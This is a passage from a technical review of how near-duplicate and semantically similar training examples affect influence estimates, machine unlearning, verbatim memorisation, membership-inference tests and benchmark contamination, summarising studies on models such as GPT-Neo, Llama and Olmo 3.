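Σᵢ *a*ᵢ + (1 / 2*N*²) Σᵢⱼ κᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the ordinary estimate for example *i*, *N* is the size of the training set, and both sums run over the members of *S*. The interaction κᵢⱼ is positive when the two examples move the parameters in directions that affect the target similarly. For a group of identical examples, the first sum grows in proportion to the group's size and the second in proportion to its square. Removing a group of helpful, similar examples therefore does more damage than the first sum predicts, and adding such a group does less good.

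For logistic regression with two classes, κ is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a similarity between their inputs. Two similar examples with the same label have a positive κ, so they are partly redundant. If their labels differ, κ is negative, and the examples help more together than separately because they show where the boundary between the classes is.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They built groups of similar examples, removed each group and retrained the model. In all six cases, their estimate ranked the groups' real effects better than the plain sum did, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher. The pair term also improved the choice of training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks after training on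 examples chosen with the pair term, 63.0 with random examples, and 57.3 with examples chosen by the plain sum.

The pair term cannot fully solve the problem of the three rewordings. It uses the trained model's gradients, so with a squared error, both sums are zero for a group that the model fits exactly, even if removing the whole group would make the model's predictions much worse. Finding such an effect requires retraining without the group.

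### Self-influence and near-duplicates in GPT-Neo

Meeus and colleagues measured how shared influence affects memorisation in a language model. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of 1,500 records from Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 further records, each in five versions, one with the true answer and four near-duplicates with one token replaced at random. They then calculated the influence of every record on every other.

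| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Match between the model's answer and the true one (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, yet the models reproduced their answers about five times as well. Ranking records by self-influence to find the texts a model is most likely to repeat would therefore have put these two groups in the wrong order. An average BLEU score of 0.363 still means partial overlap rather than word-for-word copying, and scores varied widely between records.

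The four altered copies, each with one token changed, only partly substituted for the true record. Each version had an even chance of being in any training set. If any single version had been enough, the true record would have mattered only when all four altered copies were missing, which happens in one case in 16. Its self-influence would then have been about 0.09, well below the 0.495 that Meeus and colleagues found.

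The third row of the table suggests a way to find near-duplicates without comparing the examples themselves. A unique record is by far the largest influence on itself, but a record with near-duplicates has several influences of almost equal size. Meeus and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,000 image classifiers trained on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Among pictures with above-median self-influence, the one with the smallest ratio of largest to second-largest influence had a self-influence of 0.6680. A second picture, visibly a near-duplicate, had an influence on it of 0.6681. The five pictures with the next smallest ratios also had near-duplicates.

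### Unlearning a target whose neighbours stay

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. This is more complicated if neighbours can still support a prediction after an example is removed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting Similar Samples* and concluded that when similar examples remain, most existing methods fail, including retraining from scratch, which other researchers treat as the standard of success.

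Xu and colleagues built three image datasets from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each has 500 pictures, made up of three targets, five similar pictures per target and 482 others. To make a similar picture, they divided the target into blocks of two by two pixels and blacked out a random 30 per cent of the blocks for digits, 10 per cent for clothing and 5 per cent for CIFAR-10. Copies made by adding noise instead gave similar results. The text dataset has 5,000 questions with answers from PKU-Alignment, a collection for research on safe models. For each of 50 targets, they had a language model write 100 rewordings and kept 50 of them after filtering. The other 2,450 were ordinary items from the same collection.

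For images, they used retraining without the target and fine-tuning with changed labels. For text, they used eight variants of four approaches:

- gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target;
- negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the target's answer as a bad one;
- task vectors, which change the model by arithmetic on its parameters;
- fine-tuning on random answers to the target's question.

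Some variants also penalised changes in the model's behaviour on the remaining data. The models were small, from 1 to 3 billion parameters, and included versions of Llama 3.2 and GPT-Neo.

Xu and colleagues checked the image models by reconstructing training pictures from the parameters before and after unlearning. Each time, they took the reconstruction closest to the target and scored their similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures. After retraining, the score dropped sharply if the training data had no similar pictures but stayed high if it had some. For text, they asked the model the target's question and used ROUGE to score the overlap between its answer and the original. After unlearning, almost all scores were higher when the training data included rewordings. The models also still answered the rewordings better than before fine-tuning, except under one method, which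 damaged their ability to answer these questions at all.

These results don't show how much information about the target remained after its removal. A copy of a CIFAR-10 picture with 5 per cent of its blocks blacked out looks very similar to the original. If the reconstruction recovers that copy, it will score highly against the target, even though the model was retrained without the target. A fairer test would compare the score with the similarity between the target and the copies left in the data.

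The text experiments have no retrained model to compare with, because Xu and colleagues considered retraining a language model too expensive. But the targets appeared only in the fine-tuning data, which had 5,000 items. Fine-tuning the public model again without a target would have shown what score the rewordings alone produce.

A third text experiment gives better evidence that some of the targets' effect remained after unlearning. Xu and colleagues kept the rewordings out of the training data, unlearned the targets, and then asked the model the reworded questions. It still answered them better than before fine-tuning. They suggest this happened because unlearning fails to remove similar training examples, but the training data in this experiment contained none. More likely, the methods left some of the targets' own effect in place. Fine-tuning on the other items may also have taught the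 model the style of the answers, which could have been checked with a control model fine-tuned without the targets.

To address this, Xu and colleagues borrowed from robustness training, which teaches models to cope with altered inputs. For images, they removed the target along with the 3, 5, 7 or 10 most similar pictures and then retrained. Removing more pictures made the reconstructions less like the target, and they differed clearly from it once all five copies were gone. On the clothing dataset, removing five extra pictures lowered accuracy by only 0.5 per cent compared with removing the target alone. For text, they added random noise to the target's internal embeddings during unlearning, unlearned several paraphrases at once, and penalised changes on other data. Noise alone was hard to tune, but the combination brought scores on the rewordings back to about their level before fine-tuning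 and changed general ability little.

### Testing the argument

The conclusion that retraining fails depends on an argument about what unlearning must remove, as well as on the experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that unlearning must eliminate a target's whole influence, and that similar examples share this influence. On this view, any method that leaves the similar examples in place also leaves some of the target's influence.

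To show that influence is shared, they define the influence of an example *x* on a model *M* as the mutual information *I*(*x*; *M*), the amount that knowing one tells about the other. For a target *x*ᵢ and a similar example *x*ⱼ, a standard identity gives

*I*(*x*ⱼ; *M*) = *I*(*x*ⱼ; *M* | *x*ᵢ) + *I*(*x*ⱼ; *x*ᵢ; *M*)

The first term on the right is the information *x*ⱼ gives about the model once *x*ᵢ is known, and the second is the information they share. According to the theorem, the first term is smaller than *I*(*x*ⱼ; *M*). This is true exactly when the shared information is positive. Xu and colleagues assume that it is positive because the examples are similar, so the proof only restates their assumption.

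Shared information can be negative, even for very similar examples. Suppose two labels are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree nine times out of ten, and a model records only whether they differ. Either label alone gives no information about the model. Once one label is known, the other determines the model completely, which amounts to about 0.47 bits of information. The theorem's inequality is then reversed. This model is artificial, but the pairs with different labels that Heo and colleagues describe also have more effect together than separately.

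The assumption is reasonable for near-copies with the same label, and the drop in self-influence that Meeus and colleagues measured supports it. But that drop also supports the opposite of Xu and colleagues' conclusion, because a target that adds little to what its neighbours already provide has little effect of its own to remove.

The rest of the argument depends on what "influence" means. Xu and colleagues say that after unlearning, the target's influence on the model should be zero. But if influence is defined as mutual information, it can be positive even for an example that nobody ever collected, as long as the example resembles something in the training data. For instance, a model trained on ordinary arithmetic problems carries some information about Janet's question. The question's influence would therefore stay above zero even if the model were retrained without it or had never been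 trained on it.

### As if the example had been absent

Researchers more often define success by comparison with a retrained model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, cite a definition under which an unlearning method succeeds if, for every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[*U* in *R*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*A*(*D* \ *S*) in *R*] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. *U* is the unlearned model, *A*(*D* \ *S*) is a model trained without the set *S*, and ε and δ are small allowances. Retraining meets this condition with both allowances at zero, so by this definition it cannot fail. In the case of the three rewordings, the right result of deleting A is a model that still answers correctly with a probability of 0.8.

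This standard is appealing because it removes what the example caused, leaves alone what the model learned from other data, and treats a deleted example like any example the model never saw. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without 5,000 of its 40,000 training pictures. The retrained model classified 86.3 per cent of the deleted pictures correctly, about the same as the 85.9 per cent it scored on the test set. It had trained on neither set, so its accuracy on the deleted pictures is not evidence that it failed to forget them.

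Polat and colleagues call the error that retraining leaves on a deleted record its deletion floor. They show that one retained neighbour is enough to limit it:

error on the target ≤ error on the neighbour + difference between the two predictions + difference between the two labels

In a simulation with families of similar records, one record was deleted and the model was retrained. When no other record from the same family remained, the median error was 0.326 times the original model's average test error. It fell to 0.041 times when one remained and 0.020 times when fifteen remained.

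Pushing the error above the floor makes the model less like a retrained one. Polat and colleagues calculate that raising an expected loss from 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, requires an ε of at least log 5, so the definition would have to allow some outcomes to be five times as likely as under retraining. In tests on crystal data, gradient ascent raised the error on deleted records to about three times the floor and increased the error on other records by 8 per cent. An unusually bad prediction can also reveal that someone asked for a deletion. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues count both such errors and damage to the deleted pictures' closest neighbours as failures. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise aims to preserve performance on retained examples that are closely related to the deleted ones. Xu and colleagues' image remedy, by contrast, deletes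 such closely related examples.

A model can have a low error on a deleted example even though the deletion changed its prediction. Polat and colleagues compared two models on the same 200 deleted crystals. After retraining, the larger model, which also had a weaker penalty, had the lower error on 132 of them, but its predictions moved further than the smaller model's on 172.

Faster unlearning methods can still fail when judged against a retrained model. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned image classifiers sometimes recognised slightly altered versions of deleted pictures when a retrained classifier did not. On CIFAR-10, this happened for over 7 per cent of the deleted pictures. These neighbours were test inputs rather than training data, so the difference came from what the unlearning method had left behind.

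The right result also depends on data that the unlearning method may not have. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, training on example A alone might produce the same model as training on three similar examples, A, B and C, with a probability of 0.8 for the same answer. Deleting A should lower that probability to 0.2 in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second. A method that uses only the model and A has the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot give the right result in both.

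### Removing what the neighbours share

Retraining without one example doesn't help someone who wants the information in it removed if other examples repeat that information. If six web pages give a person's address, a model retrained without one of them can still learn the address from the other five. This is a bigger problem because Meeus and colleagues found that texts with near-duplicates were the easiest to extract, although each copy had a modest effect by the standard measure.

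Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge or the effect of poisoned data have the same problem, since they rarely find every relevant example. Triantafillou and colleagues propose distinguishing "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which uses some examples of a behaviour to remove the behaviour itself. The goal of unlearning is to match a model trained without any example of the behaviour. For the three rewordings, untraining A leaves the probability at 0.8, while unlearning how to solve the duck question lowers it to 0.2. If the developer lists all three rewordings for deletion, the goals of untraining and unlearning are the same.

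Retraining after removing only the target falls short of the broader aim, as Xu and colleagues say. The best case for their view is stronger than their theorem suggests, because they made all their similar examples from the targets, and those masked copies and rewordings would not have existed without them. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who introduced machine unlearning in 2015, wrote of forgetting data "and their lineages". A copy belongs to the lineage of its original in a way that an independent photograph of the same subject does not. This supports removing copies and paraphrases, but not every similar example.

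Without a limit of this kind, the broader aim doesn't specify where removal should stop. Janet's question shares its arithmetic with thousands of others, and removing everything they share would remove the ability to subtract and multiply. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition of unlearning doesn't cover general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, that can't be traced to a particular set of training examples. A similarity threshold would set a limit, but the result would depend on the chosen measure and cut-off.

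### Deletion requests

Xu and colleagues read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act as requiring complete removal of an item's influence, and say that leaving similar examples in place undermines both laws. Triantafillou and colleagues class requests to delete a user's data as untraining, so retraining the model without that data would satisfy them. Neither paper settles the legal question, and Polat and colleagues warn against inferring compliance with any law from a prediction that stays accurate after retraining.

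Both laws give people rights over their personal data rather than over particular training examples. A request about an address plausibly covers every copy and paraphrase that contains it, including ones the person doesn't know about, but probably not a stranger's record that merely looks similar. The developer therefore first has to find every place the person's data appears. Retraining without all of them would also meet the stricter technical standard. Similarity search can help find candidates, but someone still has to check whether each one contains the person's data. Deleting everything above a similarity threshold, as in the image remedy, could remove other people's data that nobody asked to delete.

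## Near-copies: text a model reproduces without having been trained on it

Deleting every copy of a text from a training set requires a rule for what counts as a copy. Claiming that a company trained a model on a novel, or that a model has memorised a document, requires the same rule. Researchers call this rule a definition of membership, and a text that satisfies it is a member of the training set.

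### What counts as being in the training set

Under the strictest definition, a text is a member only if it appears in the training data token for token. A looser and more common definition uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, count a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. When *n* equals the length of the text, this requires an exact match. Developers choose very different lengths when they check for overlap with test data. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3.

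Other definitions count a text as a member of the training set if some training text lies within a chosen distance of it. One such measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Cosine similarity between embeddings can be used instead.

All of these definitions miss some neighbours. If a copy of a 100-token passage differs only at the 34th and 67th tokens, it shares no run longer than 33 tokens with the original, so a search for 50-token runs misses it. An edit-distance limit of 10 catches this copy but misses one with 40 tokens of unrelated text inserted. Looser definitions also match unrelated texts, which often share short phrases. Liu and colleagues lost about 0.05 per cent of their training data when they removed exact copies of a large set of sequences, and about 31 per cent when they removed everything that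 shared a five-token run with any of those sequences.

### Altered copies of a planted passage

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) used artificial passages to measure how much a copy that falls outside the definition affects a model. They had Llama 2 7B write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and planted half of them, each with nine altered copies, in 100 public-domain books. They then trained four small language models on the books for one pass.

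The study measured memorisation with membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model gives a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. The training was repeated with different numbers of exact copies to find how many would make the guesses as accurate as the altered copies did. This gives each altered copy a value ρ, which is 1 if it adds as much as an exact copy and 0 if it adds nothing. The values below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

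| How the copies differed from the 100-token original | Approximate edits needed to undo the change | Value of one copy (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 4 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 40 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 10 | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 10 | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 50 | 0.19 |
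| One random token inserted after every token | 99 | 0.21 |

The other three models gave similar results, with values of at least 0.60 for 10 replaced tokens and 0.13 for 50. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore had a larger effect than a single exact copy.

Part of the effect comes from the individual pieces. When Shilov and colleagues scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the data, each full set was still worth 0.48. Copies with tokens inserted between the pieces had higher values, which shows that the models also learned which pieces belong together. Order mattered a good deal, as reversing the order of a tenth of the token pairs lowered the value to about 0.53. But when 10-token pieces were shuffled until half the pairs were reversed, a copy was still worth 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the pieces were scattered.

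The training data always included the original passage once, alongside its altered copies. The experiment therefore shows that near-duplicates strengthen a model's memory of a text it has seen. It does not show indirect influence as defined earlier, because that requires the target to be absent from the training data.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mostly syntactic, in that it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. A copy with 10 tokens replaced at random had a value of 0.54, compared with 0.65 when the replacements fitted the context. With 15 fitting replacements, the value fell to 0.52.

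They also had three language models paraphrase the planted passages.

| Source of the copies | Average number of four-token runs shared with the original | Value of one copy (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

The paraphrases that kept more of the wording were worth more, but three paraphrasing models are too few to separate wording from meaning, since GPT-4o may also have preserved the meaning best. Even GPT-4o's paraphrases were worth less than copies in which 15 random tokens had distorted the meaning (0.43), which is stronger evidence that wording matters more than meaning.

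The conclusion is about reproducing exact wording, because that is what the test measures. A model could learn a passage's content from paraphrases without becoming much more likely to produce its words. Llama 2 7B learned to answer arithmetic questions from reworded versions of them, as described at the start, but that test measured whether the answers were right. Model size may matter too. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, and Kazdan and colleagues found that meaning has more effect on training in more capable models. Shilov and colleagues also acknowledge that they continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch.

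### Near-copies in real training data

Large training sets contain many near-copies even after cleaning. SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, was made by removing near-identical documents from a collection about twice its size. Shilov and colleagues still found more than 700,000 sequences that appear in it at least 1,000 times, because different documents can contain the same passage. They picked 100 sequences that appear about 1,000 times each and searched 5 per cent of the collection for altered versions. From this they estimated that each sequence has about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits in the whole collection, and more than 20,000 within 50. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

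Shilov and colleagues found that a copy within 14 edits has between 0.6 and 1 times the effect of an exact copy. At the lower figure, 4,000 such copies would add as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actually present. This assumes that values measured with nine altered copies still hold for thousands. The sequences are also unusual, since Shilov and colleagues chose them for being repeated and do not expect a random sequence to have many near-copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the work, covers a wider sample from The Pile, another public collection. Almost 30 per cent of the duplicated sequences in that sample had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced.

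A common way to clean data further is to delete repeated runs of 50 or more tokens. This would leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each of the 100 SlimPajama sequences.

### Removing a text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested whether neighbours can make a model reproduce a text that was removed from its training data. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these sequences. They removed those sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch, and tested it on the same sequences.

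| What they removed from the training data | Share of training tokens removed | Share of sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (50 tokens) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing a 20-token run | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing a 10-token run | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing a five-token run | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact removal, the share was 40 to 48 per cent across four model sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

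Most of the sequences that survived exact removal seem to have come from near-copies. Liu and colleagues searched the data for neighbours of six surviving sequences, two for each of the three weaker filters, and found neighbours for all six. One sequence was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quote with small differences in punctuation and capital letters. Another was an advertisement for custom essays that appears with a different essay title each time. The sample is small, which they attribute to the resources the search required.

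The other cause was predictability. With the strictest filter, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as the ten times table, the alphabet in a glossary, or a list of dates and weekdays. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalisation, in which a model produces a surprising text without a near-copy or a pattern to draw on.

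The 40 per cent is a share of the texts that the first model could already complete, many of which were standard wording from the tops of web pages. The share would probably be much lower for ordinary passages. Still, retraining without a text, the usual standard for unlearning, does not guarantee that the model will stop producing it word for word.

### A target present only in disguise

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built the neighbours on purpose. As targets, they chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and part of a Google blog post on a quantum chip. For each target, they created up to 2,000 disguised versions. Each version kept some of the target's information and hid the rest, so it shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the target. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these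 versions.

Many of the models reproduced the target word for word or nearly so, sometimes after only a few training steps. Larger models generally did better, but even the smallest reproduced one of the texts exactly. One type of disguise mostly failed, especially when the model was given only short pieces at a time. Image models have also reproduced pictures from disguised data.

The disguised versions together contain the whole target, and nobody could have made them without it. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that changing the distance measure would not be enough, because a definition that compares the target with one training text at a time ignores what the person who assembled the data knew. The same weakness affects goldfish loss, a training method meant to prevent verbatim memorisation by leaving some tokens out of the loss. If the data contains several near-copies and the method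 skips different tokens in each, the model can learn the tokens skipped in one copy from the others.

### What membership tests can show

These results complicate copyright claims, because a model's ability to complete a long, unpredictable passage from a novel does not by itself show that the developer copied the novel. The training data almost certainly contained that wording in some form, but it may have come from a review, a fan site or another book that quotes the novel.

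Similar text also complicates membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, note that a test may flag a book as a member even after the developer has removed it, because online discussions of the book remain. Some researchers have proposed counting a text as a member whenever a close neighbour is in the data. Mangaokar and colleagues showed that someone who can tamper with the training data can mislead the tests under this definition too.

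The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, on 100,000 background texts and 500 test texts, and held back another 500 test texts. They then replaced some training texts with others designed to mislead the membership tests, without changing which test texts counted as members. Each member still had a neighbour in the training data, but that neighbour left little trace of the member in the model. For each non-member, they added texts outside its neighbourhood that affected the model much as a neighbour would.

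They scored the tests by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means the test is almost always wrong. The figures below are for the most accurate test on a set of texts containing personal information. This test compares the model's loss with another model's.

| Definition of membership | AUC before tampering | AUC after tampering |
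|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.625 | 0.022 |
| Shared seven-token run | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| Edit distance of at most 48 per cent of the text's length | 0.642 | 0.337 |

Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that accuracy and resistance to tampering pull against each other. If a test's advantage is the average score of members minus the average score of non-members, then

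advantage before tampering + advantage after tampering ≤ δ

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they stand in for. With perfect imitation, δ is zero, so a test that scores members 0.3 higher on clean data scores them at least 0.3 lower after tampering. In the experiment, the test in the table was the best of five on clean data and the worst after tampering under all four definitions.

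They describe a hypothetical author who plants such texts online and then sues a developer whose training data contains nothing that both sides would count as a copy. The experiment covers only fine-tuning, where ten planted texts for each non-member make up a larger share of the data than they would in training a large model from scratch. The tests were also weak even without tampering, since an AUC of about 0.64 would be poor evidence in court.

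### Counting near-verbatim copies as members

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reject the conclusion that reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They treat near-copies as members, on the grounds that the model has seen the content even if the spelling or tokens differ slightly. A sequence *s* is a member if

*d*(*y*, *s*) ≤ ε for at least one training sequence *y* of the same length

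where *d* is a measure such as edit distance and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Setting ε to zero gives exact matching. A text is a non-member only if the training data contains nothing within the tolerance, so leaving out the text itself is not enough.

Cooper and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues failed to account for near-copies among the texts they treated as non-members. But the two papers partly agree, since Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving sequences as members under another definition. Cooper and colleagues' new definition does settle cases like the Sixth Amendment, where the words the model had to produce appear elsewhere in the data with a small "s" in "State". That difference is well within the five edits per 50 tokens that they allow in one experiment.

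Predictable texts need a further step, because a model can complete them without having seen a near-copy. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the text in question with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from before and after the data was collected. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of the older passages and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent, but the only newer passage it reproduced turned out not to be new to the model. This comparison controls how often the method wrongly reports memorisation across many texts, but it cannot rule out a mistake about one particular text.

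The definition excludes some copies that exceed the tolerance but still affect the model. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, a copy with ten random tokens between its pieces had as much effect as 0.70 of an exact copy, even though restoring the original takes 40 deletions. The definition also excludes paraphrases and translations. Cooper and colleagues use simple distances partly because a measure of meaning would probably fail to separate memorisation from generalisation.

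Disguised data is the hardest case. If every disguised version differs from the target by more than the tolerance, the target counts as a non-member, but the fine-tuned model may give it a far higher probability than it gives any comparison text. The method would then wrongly report that the target was in the training data. Its limit on false reports depends on non-members being selected in the same way as the comparison texts, which is not true of a target that someone has planted in disguise.

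The amount of a book that passes the test can help to rule out stray quotations as the explanation. Cooper and colleagues compared four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They found evidence of memorisation for 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but essentially none for *Killer Instinct*. Reviews and quotations could explain scattered passages, but are unlikely to account for two-thirds of a novel. Near-copies also affected the comparison texts. A later *Hunger Games* novel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so Cooper and colleagues had to remove those lines before using the book as unseen text.

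## Semantic duplicates: training on reworded test questions

Training a small model on paraphrases of a passage does little to help it reproduce the passage word for word. But a benchmark usually checks only whether the model's answer is right, so training on a reworded question can teach the model everything the benchmark measures. A developer who searches the training data for wording shared with the benchmark will miss such questions.

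### Rephrased tests in 2023

In 2023, Yang and colleagues reworded the arithmetic problems as well as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. Llama 2 7B's MMLU score rose from 45.3 to 82.0 per cent after training on reworded questions and answer options, and to 74.3 per cent after training on Chinese translations of both. CodeLlama 7B's HumanEval score rose from 32.9 to 67.7 per cent after training on rewritten Python code, but only to 45.7 per cent after training on versions in C.

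The researchers tested a search for shared ten-word sequences, and it found none of the reworded items. They therefore proposed a two-step search. An embedding search picks out the training items closest to each test question, and a language model then judges whether any of them is a rewording. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, this method found rewordings of 12.8 per cent of the HumanEval tasks.

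Yang and colleagues trained on rewordings of every test question, so their scores don't show whether a model also improves on questions with no rewording in the training data. The scores also don't show how much a few duplicates matter when mixed into ordinary data.

### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues took up both points in 2026, using Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They first searched the data for semantic duplicates of two programming benchmarks. MBPP has 427 short Python tasks for beginners, and their CodeForces set has 468 problems from programming competitions. They calculated embeddings for 1 per cent of the base model's training data and for all the data used to turn it into an assistant, about 350 million texts in total. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest texts and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether each was a semantic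 duplicate. They then used a stronger Gemini model to check the flagged pairs.

At least one duplicate turned up for every MBPP task and for about 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Few looked like leaked test questions. In 63 per cent of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the problem statements differed but the same algorithm solved both. The same was true of 43 per cent of a sample of MBPP pairs. In another 23 per cent of that sample, the training item was more general than the test item, and 19 per cent were ordinary paraphrases. One MBPP task is to write a Python function that reverses the vowels in a string. Its duplicate was a Java program from 2018, three years before MBPP appeared.

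Standard decontamination methods miss such pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the reports on nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the reports name compares wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details. Some newer work is more thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

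The number of true duplicates among the Olmo pairs depends on the judge. In the final check, the judge had to decide whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than being enough to solve it. The MBPP prompt told the judge to ignore the training item's solution. The judge accepted a faulty C function as a duplicate of a task on the volume of a sphere. The function divides the integer 4 by the integer 3, which gives 1 in C, so it returns three-quarters of the right volume.

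Small error rates also add up over many candidates. In validation, a classifier that Spiesberger and colleagues trained to detect CodeForces duplicates wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have about an even chance of at least one false match, though the second check would remove some of these. The judge also missed about 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem is a special case of the training problem, and the search skipped 99 per cent of the base model's data, so any duplicates there went undetected.

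If only the closest text counts, the shares fall to 90 per cent for MBPP and 28 per cent for CodeForces. Duplicates of simple programming tasks are clearly common, but the figure for harder problems is less certain.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. The researchers then tested the model on the half whose duplicates were in the training data (the "seen" half) and on the remaining questions (the "unseen" half). They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any gain carried over.

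They used MBPP and two reasoning benchmarks, and made the duplicates differently for each:

- MuSR has 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. Its creators generated every story from a tree of facts, so Spiesberger and colleagues could have a model write a new story from the same tree. In two further versions, they first changed one or all of the branches that don't affect the answer.
- ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles that ask, for example, who lives in which house. They reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories such as colours with shapes.
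- For MBPP, Claude wrote new task descriptions and different Python solutions, which had to pass the benchmark's tests.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The related benchmarks are True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Whole test | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
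| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | – | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates (three versions) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | – | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | – | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | – | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: all three changes together | 28.0 | 28.4 | – | 50.4 |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
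| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | – | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | – | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by 20 to 22 points with every kind of duplicate, and the two halves gained equally. Training on a question's own duplicate therefore had no measurable benefit beyond that of training on duplicates of other MuSR questions. The model got better at unseen mysteries by training on others from the same generator, even though none shared their plots. Its score on True Detective, a separate set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

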